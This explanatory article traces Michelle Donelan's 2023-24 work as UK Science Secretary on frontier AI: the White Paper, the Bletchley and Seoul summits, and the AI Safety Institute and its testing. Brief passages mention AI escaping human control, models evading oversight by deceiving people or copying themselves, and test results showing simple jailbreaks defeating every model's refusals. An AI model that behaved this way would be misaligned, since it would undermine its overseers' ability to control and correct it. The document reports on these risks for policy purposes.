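# Michelle Donelan as UK Science Secretary and her work on frontier AI, 2023 to 2024

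## A new department and its division of work with Downing Street

Michelle Donelan, a former Conservative politician, was the United Kingdom's first Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology. She held the post under Prime Minister Rishi Sunak from February 2023 until the Conservatives lost the general election of July 2024, apart from twelve weeks of maternity leave in 2023. In that time Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety and set up a state body to test advanced AI models, and the government put off passing a law on AI. Most of this work concerned frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and those about to be released. Donelan was the minister responsible, but Sunak took a close personal interest and had his own AI advisers at 10 Downing Street (No 10), so it takes some care to tell which parts of the work were hers.

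A secretary of state heads a government department, sits in the cabinet and answers to Parliament for the department's policy. The Prime Minister appoints her, and permanent civil servants work under her. The most senior civil servant, the permanent secretary, is normally also the "accounting officer", who answers personally to Parliament for the department's spending.

Sunak created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) on 7 February 2023, one of four changes he made to government structure that day. In his foreword to the UK government policy paper on the changes, he argued that he could not deliver what voters wanted without changing how the system worked, and that DSIT would make Britain the place where the next great scientific discoveries happen. Until then, science had been a junior minister's job inside the business department. Times Higher Education's *Michelle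 Donelan to lead new science department in UK government* (2023) judged that a cabinet seat put the brief in a far stronger position. Combining science and technology in one department was new, and the Institute for Government, a think tank, read it as a clear sign of Sunak's own priorities.

Donelan had been an MP since 2015 and had served as a universities minister and, for less than 36 hours as Boris Johnson's government collapsed in July 2022, as education secretary. From September 2022 she ran the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Its digital half, including the Office for Artificial Intelligence, moved with her into DSIT. In the UK government's *Science, innovation and technology takes top seat at cabinet table*, she said her job was to build on British strengths, and she listed AI first among them.

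### The White Paper

Her first large piece of AI policy came seven weeks later. A white paper is a formal statement of what a government intends to do, and Donelan presented the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) to Parliament on 29 March. It set out five principles for anyone developing or using AI:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
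- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress (people can challenge a harmful decision and get it put right)

Existing regulators would apply these principles in their own fields. The New Statesman gave the Health and Safety Executive and the Equality and Human Rights Commission as examples. The government planned no new AI regulator and, at first, no new law, though ministers expected to later give regulators a legal duty to take the principles into account.

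The government proposed to regulate how AI is used rather than the technology itself, reasoning that risk depends on use. In her foreword, Donelan compares a chatbot that summarises a long article with the same technology giving medical advice, where the level of danger is very different. The government also planned central functions to check whether the framework was working, assess risks across the economy and look ahead for gaps. A 2022 policy paper had proposed only a small coordinating layer, and many respondents had asked for more.

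The New Statesman reported one objection in May, that regulators might lack the power to curb the dangers. With frontier AI, it is also hard to say which existing regulator should be watching, because a company training a general-purpose model is not yet using it in any particular sector. Within weeks, frontier AI was the part of the subject that most interested No 10.

### February to September 2023

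The dates matter because much of what people remember about British AI policy in 2023 began while Donelan was on leave.

| Date (2023) | Event | Science Secretary |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Sunak creates DSIT | Donelan |
| March | Ministers announce plans for an AI taskforce | Donelan |
| 29 March | Donelan publishes the White Paper | Donelan |
| 24 April | Sunak and Donelan announce £100 million for the Taskforce | Donelan |
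| 28 April | Donelan's leave begins | Chloe Smith |
| May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Smith |
| Early June | Sunak announces an AI safety summit | Smith |
| 12 June | Sunak announces that the three companies will give access to their models | Smith |
| 18 June | The government names Ian Hogarth as Taskforce chair | Smith |
| 20 July | Donelan returns | Donelan |
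| 10 August | The government names Sunak's two summit representatives | Donelan |
| 4 September | Formal talks before the summit begin | Donelan |
| 7 September | Ministers rename the Taskforce | Donelan |

The Foundation Model Taskforce took its original name from foundation models, large systems trained on huge amounts of data that can do many different tasks. The UK government's April press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, was mostly about growth. The money was to be spent on infrastructure for these models and on buying them for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Ministers wanted "sovereign" capability, so that Britain would not depend entirely on others for the technology. Donelan, quoted in the release, also called safety and reliability the greatest capability Britain could develop, because the public and businesses would not adopt systems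 they did not trust.

Four days later she became a "Minister on Leave" under a 2021 law on maternity leave for ministers, and Chloe Smith, another Conservative MP, took over as Secretary of State.

Sunak led the May meeting, where he and his officials sat across the cabinet table from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Time's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes the meeting from the accounts of two people with knowledge of it. After some polite talk about the economy, Sunak surprised the three men by turning to risk and asking why they had signed a declaration that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He invited them to a summit and got each of them to agree that the Taskforce could examine new models before release.

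Both results became public in June. Sunak announced the summit around the time of his first trip to the White House, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023). On 12 June he told a technology conference in London that the companies had promised "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. Time reports that a small team inside Downing Street was still trying to establish what this meant. The government first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up the trained network and the companies' most valuable property. The companies would not consider it. Officials then realised they could run their tests through an ordinary chat interface, and dropped the request.

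Hogarth's appointment followed on 18 June. The search for a chair had started in April, when Donelan was still in post, but the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* quotes Smith as Technology Secretary. The announcement describes safety research in the run-up to the summit as a key focus for the coming months and no longer mentions the public-service pilots announced in April.

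The deal on model access, the decision to hold a summit and the choice of chair all came during Donelan's twelve weeks away. Neither the government's announcements nor Time's account of the May meeting describes her as having a part in any of them. She may have heard about them or been consulted, but no public evidence supports crediting her with them.

It is less clear whether policy itself changed in her absence. *Is the government's approach to AI hardening?* (Hayward, 2023), published the day after Sunak's London speech, noted that the government had been briefing journalists about a tougher line since the spring, and that Sunak now sounded warier than the White Paper had. But the five principles and the reliance on existing regulators were still in place when DSIT reported to the Commons in September (UK Parliament, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update*, 2023). Ministers had by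 then renamed the Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, to acknowledge its role in evaluating risks to public safety and global security. Its list of jobs still included helping public services to use AI, though this was now listed last.

### Who did what

Sunak set the direction, with early help from outside government. Matt Clifford ran Entrepreneur First, a firm that invests in people who want to start technology companies, and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a state funder of ambitious research. A newspaper profile carried by Magzter says Clifford brokered a meeting between Sunak and Altman shortly before Sunak became Prime Minister in October 2022. Sunak was impressed by an early demonstration but did not immediately see its implications. According to a profile in Time, Clifford helped design the Taskforce in the spring of 2023 and advised both Sunak and the Technology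 Secretary on it until Hogarth arrived.

In August Clifford took on a second role. The UK government's *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations* named him and Jonathan Black as the Prime Minister's representatives for the summit, a job that diplomats call "sherpa". Black brought diplomatic experience, having been Britain's sherpa for the G7 and G20 and a deputy national security adviser. Donelan welcomed the appointments, but the two men represented Sunak. The posts were temporary, and Clifford told MPs in November that he would leave that Friday (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). He has since joined Anthropic, as openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI* reported, and Sunak now works with the company too.

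Henry de Zoete was Sunak's adviser on AI in No 10 from 2023 to 2024. He had been a special adviser at the education department and digital director of the Vote Leave campaign, and had then founded a company that switched households to cheaper energy deals. His No 10 job was a civil service post (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*), so he was formally an official rather than a political appointee.

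Hogarth was a technology investor who had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. As chair he had what ministers called delegated authority, modelled on the taskforce that bought Britain's Covid vaccines, so that he could make decisions quickly. Because he had invested in the industry, he agreed to sell personal holdings in companies building foundation models or safety tools for them. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* describes him as still chairing the Institute in July 2026, after the government that created his post had left office.

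According to the April and June announcements, the Taskforce, or its chair, reported directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. The September statement adds that a senior DSIT official oversaw the Taskforce's civil servants and reported to the department's permanent secretary as accounting officer. Hogarth could therefore take a question directly to Sunak, while Donelan's department was responsible for the public money. Clifford, Sunak's representative, became vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board in September, which gave him a formal role in the Taskforce and tied its work to the summit.

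DSIT's officials did much of the less visible work. By September they had set up a central team to identify and monitor AI risks, as the White Paper had promised. Clifford represented Sunak, but he spoke of "landing in the Department" for his ten weeks on the summit and praised the depth of its AI expertise. Emran Mian, the DSIT director general who gave evidence alongside him, spoke for the Institute on its budget, recruitment and purpose. The Prime Minister's people relied on the department's staff, so the division between No 10 and DSIT was less tidy than the job titles suggest.

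The division of work confused outsiders at the time. On the day the government named Clifford and Black, the law firm Akin Gump listed who in the British government was in charge of the summit as one of the open questions (Akin Gump's *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023)). In practice, according to a UK government notice in September, Donelan launched the formal engagement with other countries while Clifford and Black began the actual discussions. At the summit, Sunak chaired one set of talks on the second day and Donelan chaired another.

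Donelan was the responsible minister rather than the person who had the idea. She put her name to the White Paper, announced the Taskforce's funding with Sunak, and after her return took charge of the public side of the summit preparations. This was real work, and she was formally responsible if things went wrong.

### Two accounts of who founded the Institute

In May 2024, Donelan announced a San Francisco office for the AI Safety Institute, the body that grew out of the Taskforce, and said that "the Prime Minister and I founded" the Institute (City AM, *UK's AI Safety Institute set to open in San Francisco*). The UK government's official biography, *Henry De Zoete*, instead says that de Zoete "led the UK's AI strategy", including the establishment of the Institute and the Bletchley Park summit. The Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete* gives nearly the same account, and neither biography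 mentions Donelan.

These are all people's accounts of their own careers, or close to it, and the two biographies are hardly independent of each other. The claims are also partly compatible. Ministers found public bodies in the sense that they make the decision and answer for it, and an adviser can lead the work without having the power to decide anything. Donelan said the team had taken "just over a year" to build, but the Institute had existed under that name for only six months, so she was counting from the Taskforce of April 2023, which she did announce jointly with Sunak.

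The other evidence suggests that the initiative came more from Downing Street. Sunak obtained the promise of model access himself, and a No 10 team worked on what it meant. Clifford, who helped design the Taskforce, was advising both Sunak and the Technology Secretary. Oliver Ilott, a founding director of the Institute, had previously led the domestic affairs team in the Prime Minister's private office, according to the UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. "Co-founder" fairly describes Donelan's formal role but gives her too much credit for the idea and the early drive behind it.

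### Relations with No 10

There is little public evidence of how Donelan and No 10 got on, with no well-sourced account of a quarrel over AI and little sign of a close partnership. Time describes strain in the summer of 2023 between the government and the AI companies, not between Donelan and No 10. When an MP asked Mian whether the Secretary of State would attend future summits, he replied that she and Sunak had both given the subject "a massive amount of time". This is some evidence that both were involved, but a civil servant speaking in public about his own minister was unlikely to say otherwise.

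Dunlop wrote *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* for the Institute for Government in July 2026, when a later prime minister was breaking up the department. She argues that creating DSIT was sensible but concedes that at the start it "struggled to exercise clout across government". She gives no example from AI policy. On AI, a weak department with a keen prime minister could still get a good deal done if the two wanted the same thing, and on the published evidence they did.

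In October 2023, in a dispute unrelated to AI, Donelan publicly accused two academics on a research funding advisory group of sharing extremist views. She withdrew the allegations in March 2024, and DSIT paid £15,000 in compensation to one of the academics, who had begun a libel action, as well as legal costs. Sunak kept her in the cabinet until the election four months later, so she kept his support, although a prime minister that close to an election has other reasons to avoid losing a minister.

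## The Bletchley Park summit, autumn 2023

On 4 September 2023 the UK government published five objectives for the summit. Donelan launched the formal preparations that week, while Sunak's representatives began the talks with countries and companies. She had hosted a roundtable for civil society groups the week before. About 150 people were to meet on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, the country house where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. The government wanted the meeting to produce:

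- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and the need to act on them
- a process for countries to keep working together
- measures that individual companies should take
- areas for joint research, including evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold)
- examples of how safe development would let AI do good around the world

The summit's agenda covered risks that the most powerful systems create or make much worse, such as easier access to information that could help someone make a biological weapon. Much of the later criticism stems from this choice of risks.

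### The companies' safety policies

In September Donelan asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did. This request is the part of the summit work most clearly hers, since the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* attributes it to her as Technology Secretary.

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the nine areas Donelan asked about. Some are fairly ordinary security and disclosure measures, such as protecting a model's weights, labelling AI-generated material and giving outsiders a way to report flaws. Others cover evaluations, misuse, training data and research into risks. The first area is responsible capability scaling, which she later promoted. A company that adopts it decides in advance which risks it will watch for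 as its models become more capable, whom it will tell if it finds them, and what level of danger would make it slow down or stop until its safeguards improve.

She called this a kind of smoke alarm for AI developers in her Commons statement of 9 November, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). That is a fair description of the monitoring, but in 2023 no British law could make a company keep its promise to pause.

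Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues quickly checked six of the policies against 42 practices the government had recommended. Their group of 15 researchers gave each company up to two points per practice. Anthropic scored highest with 82%, followed by Google DeepMind and Microsoft with 75%, OpenAI with 74%, Amazon with 58% and Meta with 48%. Only Anthropic had published a scaling policy. Google DeepMind and OpenAI were still preparing theirs, and Microsoft referred to OpenAI's. None of the six invited outsiders to examine its training data. The reviewers scored documents, so a high mark is evidence of good disclosure but only weak evidence of safe practice.

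The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, was harsher. Its *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) describes most of the government's requests as fine, apart from glaring gaps such as the lack of independent risk assessment. It judges none of the companies' policies to be close to adequate, though it rates some as significantly better than others. Donelan's request had made the policies easier to compare, because the companies had answered the same questions on the same day.

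Donelan chaired the roundtable on responsible scaling on the first afternoon of the summit. The session's summary, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), called for better company policies within months rather than years, and described such policies as a baseline that could not replace government standards and regulation. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit* quotes her reporting a consensus that trusted outside organisations should run the benchmarks. The Dutch digital minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, compared the companies' presentations that day to schoolchildren marking their own homework, and afterwards wanted regulation as fast as possible.

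### Two speeches in London

On 30 October Donelan spoke in the morning at the AI Fringe, a programme of public events around the summit, and in the evening at the Guildhall in the City of London. Her morning speech, *Secretary of State speech to AI fringe*, promoted a £100 million plan for AI in healthcare before turning to risk. She said some dangers were already causing harm, while nobody could be sure if, how or when others would arrive. She thought the greatest risk was to do nothing.

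Donelan's evening speech, *Science and Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan's speech at Guildhall*, was more about industry. She separated the 0.1% of AI work at the frontier from the other 99.9%, and argued that making the frontier safer would help everyone else by giving customers more confidence. She gave no source for the figures, which were probably a way of saying "very few". The policy behind them was to concentrate on a handful of companies and avoid imposing the same rules on the rest.

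### Her opening speech

Donelan gave her fullest account of how she saw the risks in her speech opening the summit on 1 November. She called the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment" and set out four themes, each with its own roundtable that morning. The chairs' conclusions give some indication of how much agreement there was on each theme.

| Theme | What it covered | What the chair reported |
|---|---|---|
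| Global safety and security | Misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons | The best models already made attacks slightly easier for less skilled people |
| Unpredictable advances | Jumps in ability that developers do not foresee | More surprises were very likely, and developers cannot withdraw a model once they have released it openly |
| Loss of control | Very advanced systems escaping human oversight | Current models posed no existential risk, but there was too little evidence to rule it out for future ones |
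| Integration into society | Crime, election disruption, inequality | Known systems already threatened democracy, human rights and equality |

In *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*, Donelan admitted that people disagreed about whether, how and when AI's risks would materialise. She said that some were already hurting people, but that the existence of others was contentious. She did not say which risks were contentious, but she next quoted I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley: "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." This suggests that she mainly meant loss of control.

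The line comes from a 1965 paper in which Good imagined a machine better than any human at designing machines. It could design a still better one, and so on. Good thought this machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Donelan quoted the line to argue for investigating the risk, without discussing Good's reasoning, and said she wanted the summit to move the discussion from the speculative and philosophical towards the scientific and empirical.

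That position was more careful than the one she had taken at the Guildhall two days earlier, when she said that science fiction was now "science reality" and that countless experts were warning "plain and simple" of humans losing control. The conclusions of the loss-of-control roundtable were much closer to her opening speech.

Near the end she compared the task with the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. She said governments had agreed it within two years of discovering the Antarctic ozone hole and had then changed how private companies behaved. The dates are roughly right, since British scientists reported the hole in May 1985 and countries signed the treaty in September 1987. But chemists had been warning about the problem since 1974, and governments had already agreed a framework convention when the hole became public. The negotiators also knew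 which chemicals to cut, so they could write binding limits with a timetable, and they restricted trade with countries that stayed out. In 2023 there was no agreed measure of how dangerous an AI model was, and no agreed schedule for reducing the danger.

The comparison better supports acting under uncertainty, since governments signed the treaty before scientists had settled what was causing the ozone hole. But it was an awkward example for Donelan, because the treaty set binding rules and she was arguing against rushing into them.

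### What the Bletchley Declaration committed countries to

The Declaration came out that morning with the agreement of the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China. New Zealand joined in October 2024. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) recognises a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or accidental, from the most capable models. It expresses particular concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and also lists bias, privacy, fairness and human rights as matters that countries need to address.

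The Bletchley Declaration made modest commitments. Its signatories agreed to identify the risks that concerned them all and build a shared scientific understanding of them. Each would develop its own policies according to risk, and these might differ between countries. They also agreed to support an international research network, keep talking and meet again in 2024. They stated that frontier developers had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, and encouraged them to be open about their plans for measuring, monitoring and reducing harmful capabilities. The declaration set no deadlines, provided no funding, created no oversight body and did not commit any country to pass a law or test a model.

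A week later, Donelan overstated the summit declaration when she told the Commons that countries had agreed to "measure, monitor and mitigate" harmful capabilities. They had only encouraged others to be open about their plans to do so. Her claims about China were better founded. Sceptics had predicted that China would stay away, then refuse to sign, then reject further cooperation, and they had been wrong each time. Getting the American and Chinese governments to accept the same description of the risks was a diplomatic achievement. Sunak, who called the summit, and the two representatives who handled the talks for him deserve at least as much credit for it as Donelan.

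### The second day and the testing agreement

On 2 November Sunak and Donelan held separate meetings. According to the UK government's programme, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak would bring together a small group of governments, companies and experts while Donelan met her fellow ministers. The agreement on testing came out of Sunak's meeting.

According to the chairs' summaries for that day, also titled *AI Safety Summit 2023* (UK government, 2023), Donelan chaired a session on practical next steps, where ministers discussed a planned "State of the Science" report on frontier AI and worried about deepfakes in the many elections due the following year. She and the Foreign Secretary, James Cleverly, co-chaired another session on the benefits of AI in areas such as health and climate. Sunak had proposed the science report, and he announced that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio would lead it,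 but Donelan's department commissioned the work.

Ten countries took part in the testing agreement: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union joined them, along with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China did not take part. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) described the governments involved as "like-minded".

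The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) sets out the terms. Everyone accepted that new frontier models need rigorous assessment before and after release, and developers remained responsible for devising and running safety tests. Governments recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring that outsiders also evaluated models developed in their countries, especially for threats to national security and public safety. They planned to pay for more public testing capability, share results where safe, and work towards common standards. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models.

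All of this was voluntary. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) called the agreement non-binding, and the agreement's wording supports that description. It does not specify how much access a company must give, how long testers should have, or what happens if a model does badly. No government gained the power to delay a release. The UK government acknowledged in its summary that several people at the summit already thought voluntary commitments would eventually need legal force.

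Donelan nevertheless called the agreement a game changer and assured MPs that the models due in the next six months would be tested before release. Matt Rodda, speaking for Labour, asked how the government would compel a new company to join and what would stop an existing one from pulling out. Hansard records her replying that the agreement was the start of a process, and that a law would take about a year when the next models were only six months away. Her reply gave a reason for starting with a voluntary scheme but answered neither of Rodda's questions. The arrangement depended on the companies' goodwill, and the new AI Safety Institute would have to find out how much they would cooperate.

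### Extreme risks, present harms and opportunities

Trade unions and civil society groups called the summit a missed opportunity, Computer Weekly reported. They thought it focused on speculative dangers while AI was already harming people, excluded workers, and gave large technology companies too much influence. In the Commons, the Labour MP Kevin Brennan complained that the summit had also left out the creative industries. Donelan answered that a two-day meeting could not include everybody and that ministers had held separate discussions with the sector.

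The critics were right that the summit emphasised frontier risks, a focus the government had openly chosen in September. But one of the four risk roundtables was about present harms, and many participants wanted governments to tackle these as urgently as frontier risks.

Three months later, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee praised the summit in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), but concluded that the government had "pivoted too far" towards a narrow view of high-stakes safety, at the expense of opportunity. The committee pointed to the Taskforce's move from growth to safety during 2023, which ended in November with DSIT left to promote AI in public services. Ministers had also disbanded the AI Council, whose outside advisers had helped to promote the technology.

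Viscount Camrose, a junior minister in Donelan's department, conceded to the committee that the tone had veered between innovation and risk. But Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, thought the underlying work was still balanced. The committee found programmes that supported her view, including research fellowships and a scheme to help businesses adopt AI. It worried, however, that Britain could not lead on safety for long without a strong industry and strong universities, because safety work needs people with the same skills.

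The peers judged a catastrophe, which they defined as more than 1,000 British deaths and tens of billions in damage, unlikely within three years but impossible to rule out. They considered fears about human extinction exaggerated. But they thought it naive to rely on promises from a few firms and wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models, which was tougher action than Donelan sought.

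Donelan appeared before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 6 February 2024, four days after it published its report. According to the transcript, *Corrected oral evidence* (2024), she rejected the idea that the government had chosen safety over innovation. She called them "two sides of the same coin" because people would not adopt a technology that frightened them. She pointed to the summit's sessions on AI for good, the £100 million for healthcare and a new government unit for using AI in public services.

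Her speeches support her on this, since she rarely mentioned the risks without a long list of benefits. But both she and the committee could be right, because she was explaining why the government cared about safety, and the committee was asking how the government divided its attention and money.

Baroness Harding asked which risks the Institute should act on now, as opposed to researching things that might matter in 50 years. Donelan rejected this distinction because nobody knew when some of the risks would arrive. Bias and discrimination were already here, and other risks might be two years or two months away, depending on what the next models could do, so a government that prepared only for the harms it could see would be unprepared for the others.

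This is a good reason to prepare for a danger before there is proof of it. It doesn't help much in deciding how to split a budget. Donelan declined to rank the risks, saying the government should prioritise every category. Harding then asked whether the agencies dealing with near-term harms such as terrorism, cybercrime and disinformation had received more money because of AI. Donelan mentioned £10 million to help regulators with skills, and support from a central risk team, which Harding said sounded like a no.

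## The AI Safety Institute, the Seoul summit and what followed

Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute at Bletchley, and Donelan presented the paper describing it to Parliament the same month. The Frontier AI Taskforce became the Institute, a permanent body, and Ian Hogarth stayed on as chair. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) says the Institute's mission is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Donelan's foreword reuses much of her opening speech at the summit, including the lines about Sputnik and science fiction.

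The Institute had three functions: testing advanced models, researching AI safety, and passing information between governments, companies, academics and the public. Its tests were to cover misuse (such as help with cyberattacks or weapons), harm to society, the strength of a model's safeguards, and abilities that might let a system escape human control. At the time, companies did most of this testing themselves, and no outsider could verify the results. The government also argued that only a state could test for some national security risks, because testers need secret knowledge, such as how a weapon works, to judge whether a model's advice is accurate enough to be dangerous.

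Some of the Institute's research aimed to improve the tests themselves, since testers can easily underestimate what a model can do. The government also hoped the Institute could act as a go-between, because competition law and commercial secrecy limit what AI companies tell each other. The Institute provided the staff for Yoshua Bengio's international scientific report on AI safety.

The AI Safety Institute had no regulatory power. DSIT stated that it would not declare any system safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. Because the Institute was part of Donelan's department, ministers could set it up quickly, without an act of Parliament. But a company could refuse to hand over a model, or release one that had done badly in the Institute's tests, without breaking any law.

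### Donelan's evidence to MPs

On 13 December 2023 Donelan and her permanent secretary, Sarah Munby, gave evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Donelan told the MPs that the Institute could already test models and had evaluated some existing ones, which she did not name. She offered the committee a private demonstration in the new year. By contrast, officials in Brussels had told her that the EU's new AI Office would not be fully working for two or three years.

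The Labour MP Rebecca Long Bailey asked about conflicts of interest, mentioning Hogarth. Donelan answered that, by some accounts, everyone who truly understood frontier AI would fit into one train carriage, and that anyone with the right experience was bound to have ties to the industry. She left the details to Munby, who had gone through every line of Hogarth's investments with him. Hogarth was to sell the relevant ones at their value on the day of his appointment, so that he could not profit from anything he did in the unpaid job.

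These terms were strict, but the department did not plan to publish a declaration of the leadership's outside interests. Long Bailey said that MPs would have to take Munby's word for it. Munby replied that this was the usual process in government, though she might give more details once Hogarth had finished selling.

### The agreement with the United States

On 1 April 2024 Donelan and the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum of understanding between the Institute and its new American counterpart. The two bodies would develop a common approach to testing, carry out at least one joint test on a publicly available model and look into exchanging staff. On 20 May Donelan and her Canadian counterpart, François-Philippe Champagne, announced a similar partnership.

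In the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024), Hogarth credits Sunak with organising the Bletchley summit and Donelan with driving forward the American and Canadian partnerships. He answered to both of them and so had good reason to be generous, but he credited them with different things. The partnerships are among the parts of the Institute's work most safely credited to Donelan.

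Donelan announced the San Francisco office on the same day as the Canadian partnership. The Institute wanted to work closely with the Americans and recruit people who would not move to London. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in the city, and Google and Meta are nearby.

### The first published test results

Hogarth recalls that DSIT had a single AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who advised the Secretary of State on AI policy. By May 2024 the Institute had more than 30 technical researchers, and on 20 May it published its first results. It had tested five publicly available language models and labelled them by colour, so readers could not tell which company had made each one.

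| Area | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Hacking puzzles at school and university level | Several models solved simple school-level puzzles but struggled with the university ones |
| Chemistry and biology | More than 600 unpublished questions written by experts | Several models did about as well as people with PhD-level training |
| Safeguards | Harmful requests, with and without "jailbreaks" (tricks to get round a model's refusals) | Basic jailbreaks worked on all five, and some models gave harmful answers without one |
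| Autonomous systems | Tasks that a model carries out by itself using software tools | Two models completed short tasks, such as simple programming problems, but could not manage more complex ones |

Answering chemistry and biology questions well is far from enough to help somebody make a weapon, which also takes materials and laboratory skill. The same knowledge is useful to students and doctors. The safeguards result was probably more worrying, because companies relied on their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal that anyone can get round with a simple trick offers little protection.

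All five models were already on the market, so these tests could not have stopped a bad release. Hiding the models' names also spared the weakest performer embarrassment. Anonymity may have been a condition of the companies' cooperation, but it meant customers could not use the results to choose between the models.

The Institute also released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, free for anyone to use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several other national safety institutes and independent evaluators use it, including in the United States.

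### Early access to models

Donelan assured MPs in November 2023 that the models due in the next six months would be tested before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had not yet given the Institute a model to test in advance, and that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to pre-release testing. By then Anthropic had released Claude 3 and Meta Llama 3. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to put into practice.

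Hogarth's May report was more positive, describing "real engagement" from the leading companies. But it mentioned only one frontier model that the Institute had tested before release, and did not name it. On the public evidence, Donelan's assurance had not come true.

Access improved soon afterwards. In June 2024, while Donelan was still in office, Anthropic announced that the Institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and passed the results to the Americans under the agreement she had signed. That autumn the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of that model and then OpenAI's o1, and published reports on both. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes testing before release as the Institute's usual practice.

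Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the Institute highly effective and credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, a figure from DSIT's own annual report. Even so, finding a flaw before release gives the developer a chance to fix it, and the Institute could not give developers that chance with the models it tested in April 2024. The voluntary arrangement started slowly but then worked much better than early reports had suggested.

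### The Seoul summit

Britain and South Korea hosted the second AI summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Sunak and President Yoon Suk Yeol chaired a video meeting of leaders on the first day. The European Union and the ten countries that had backed the Bletchley testing agreement signed a declaration on safe, innovative and inclusive AI and agreed to build a network of safety institutes.

The most important result of the summit was a set of commitments signed by sixteen companies, including the large American developers, Zhipu AI from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below it. If a company could not keep the risk below that point, it was not to develop or release the model.

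This was responsible capability scaling, which Donelan had been promoting since the previous autumn. She had told MPs in December that she wanted all the leading companies to adopt it as a minimum. The commitments followed from her campaign, but others did much to secure them. Henry de Zoete, Sunak's AI adviser, was Britain's joint lead negotiator for Seoul, according to the Oxford Martin School.

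The commitments had weaknesses. Each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them, and no government could punish a company that broke its commitments. Several of the sixteen companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published frameworks in time for the Paris summit, but others did not.

Donelan co-hosted the ministers' day on 22 May with Lee Jong-ho, South Korea's science minister. The resulting statement, from 27 countries and the European Union, was more specific about severe risks than the Bletchley Declaration. It covered models that could meaningfully help groups obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission.

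The ministers agreed to work with companies and researchers on thresholds for such risks, meaning the levels of capability at which a model would be too dangerous without further safeguards. The Bletchley summit had barely addressed that question. But China, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration, did not sign this statement, so the more detailed text had narrower support.

Donelan also announced £8.5 million in research grants at Seoul for what the Institute called systemic safety. The grants were meant to fund research into how hospitals, banks, elections and the rest of society could withstand AI's risks, as well as whether a particular model was dangerous. Hogarth explained in his progress report that many risks depend on how people use a model, so testing the model by itself will miss them.

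### The end of her tenure

Sunak called a general election on the day Donelan was hosting ministers in Seoul. A junior minister from her department reported on the summit to the Commons the next day, shortly before Parliament closed for the campaign. Labour won the election on 4 July 2024, and Donelan lost her seat of Melksham and Devizes to the Liberal Democrats. Peter Kyle replaced her as Secretary of State.

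Labour kept the Institute but renamed it. Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that it would become the AI Security Institute, to reflect a focus on national security and crime, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025). The government also said that the Institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

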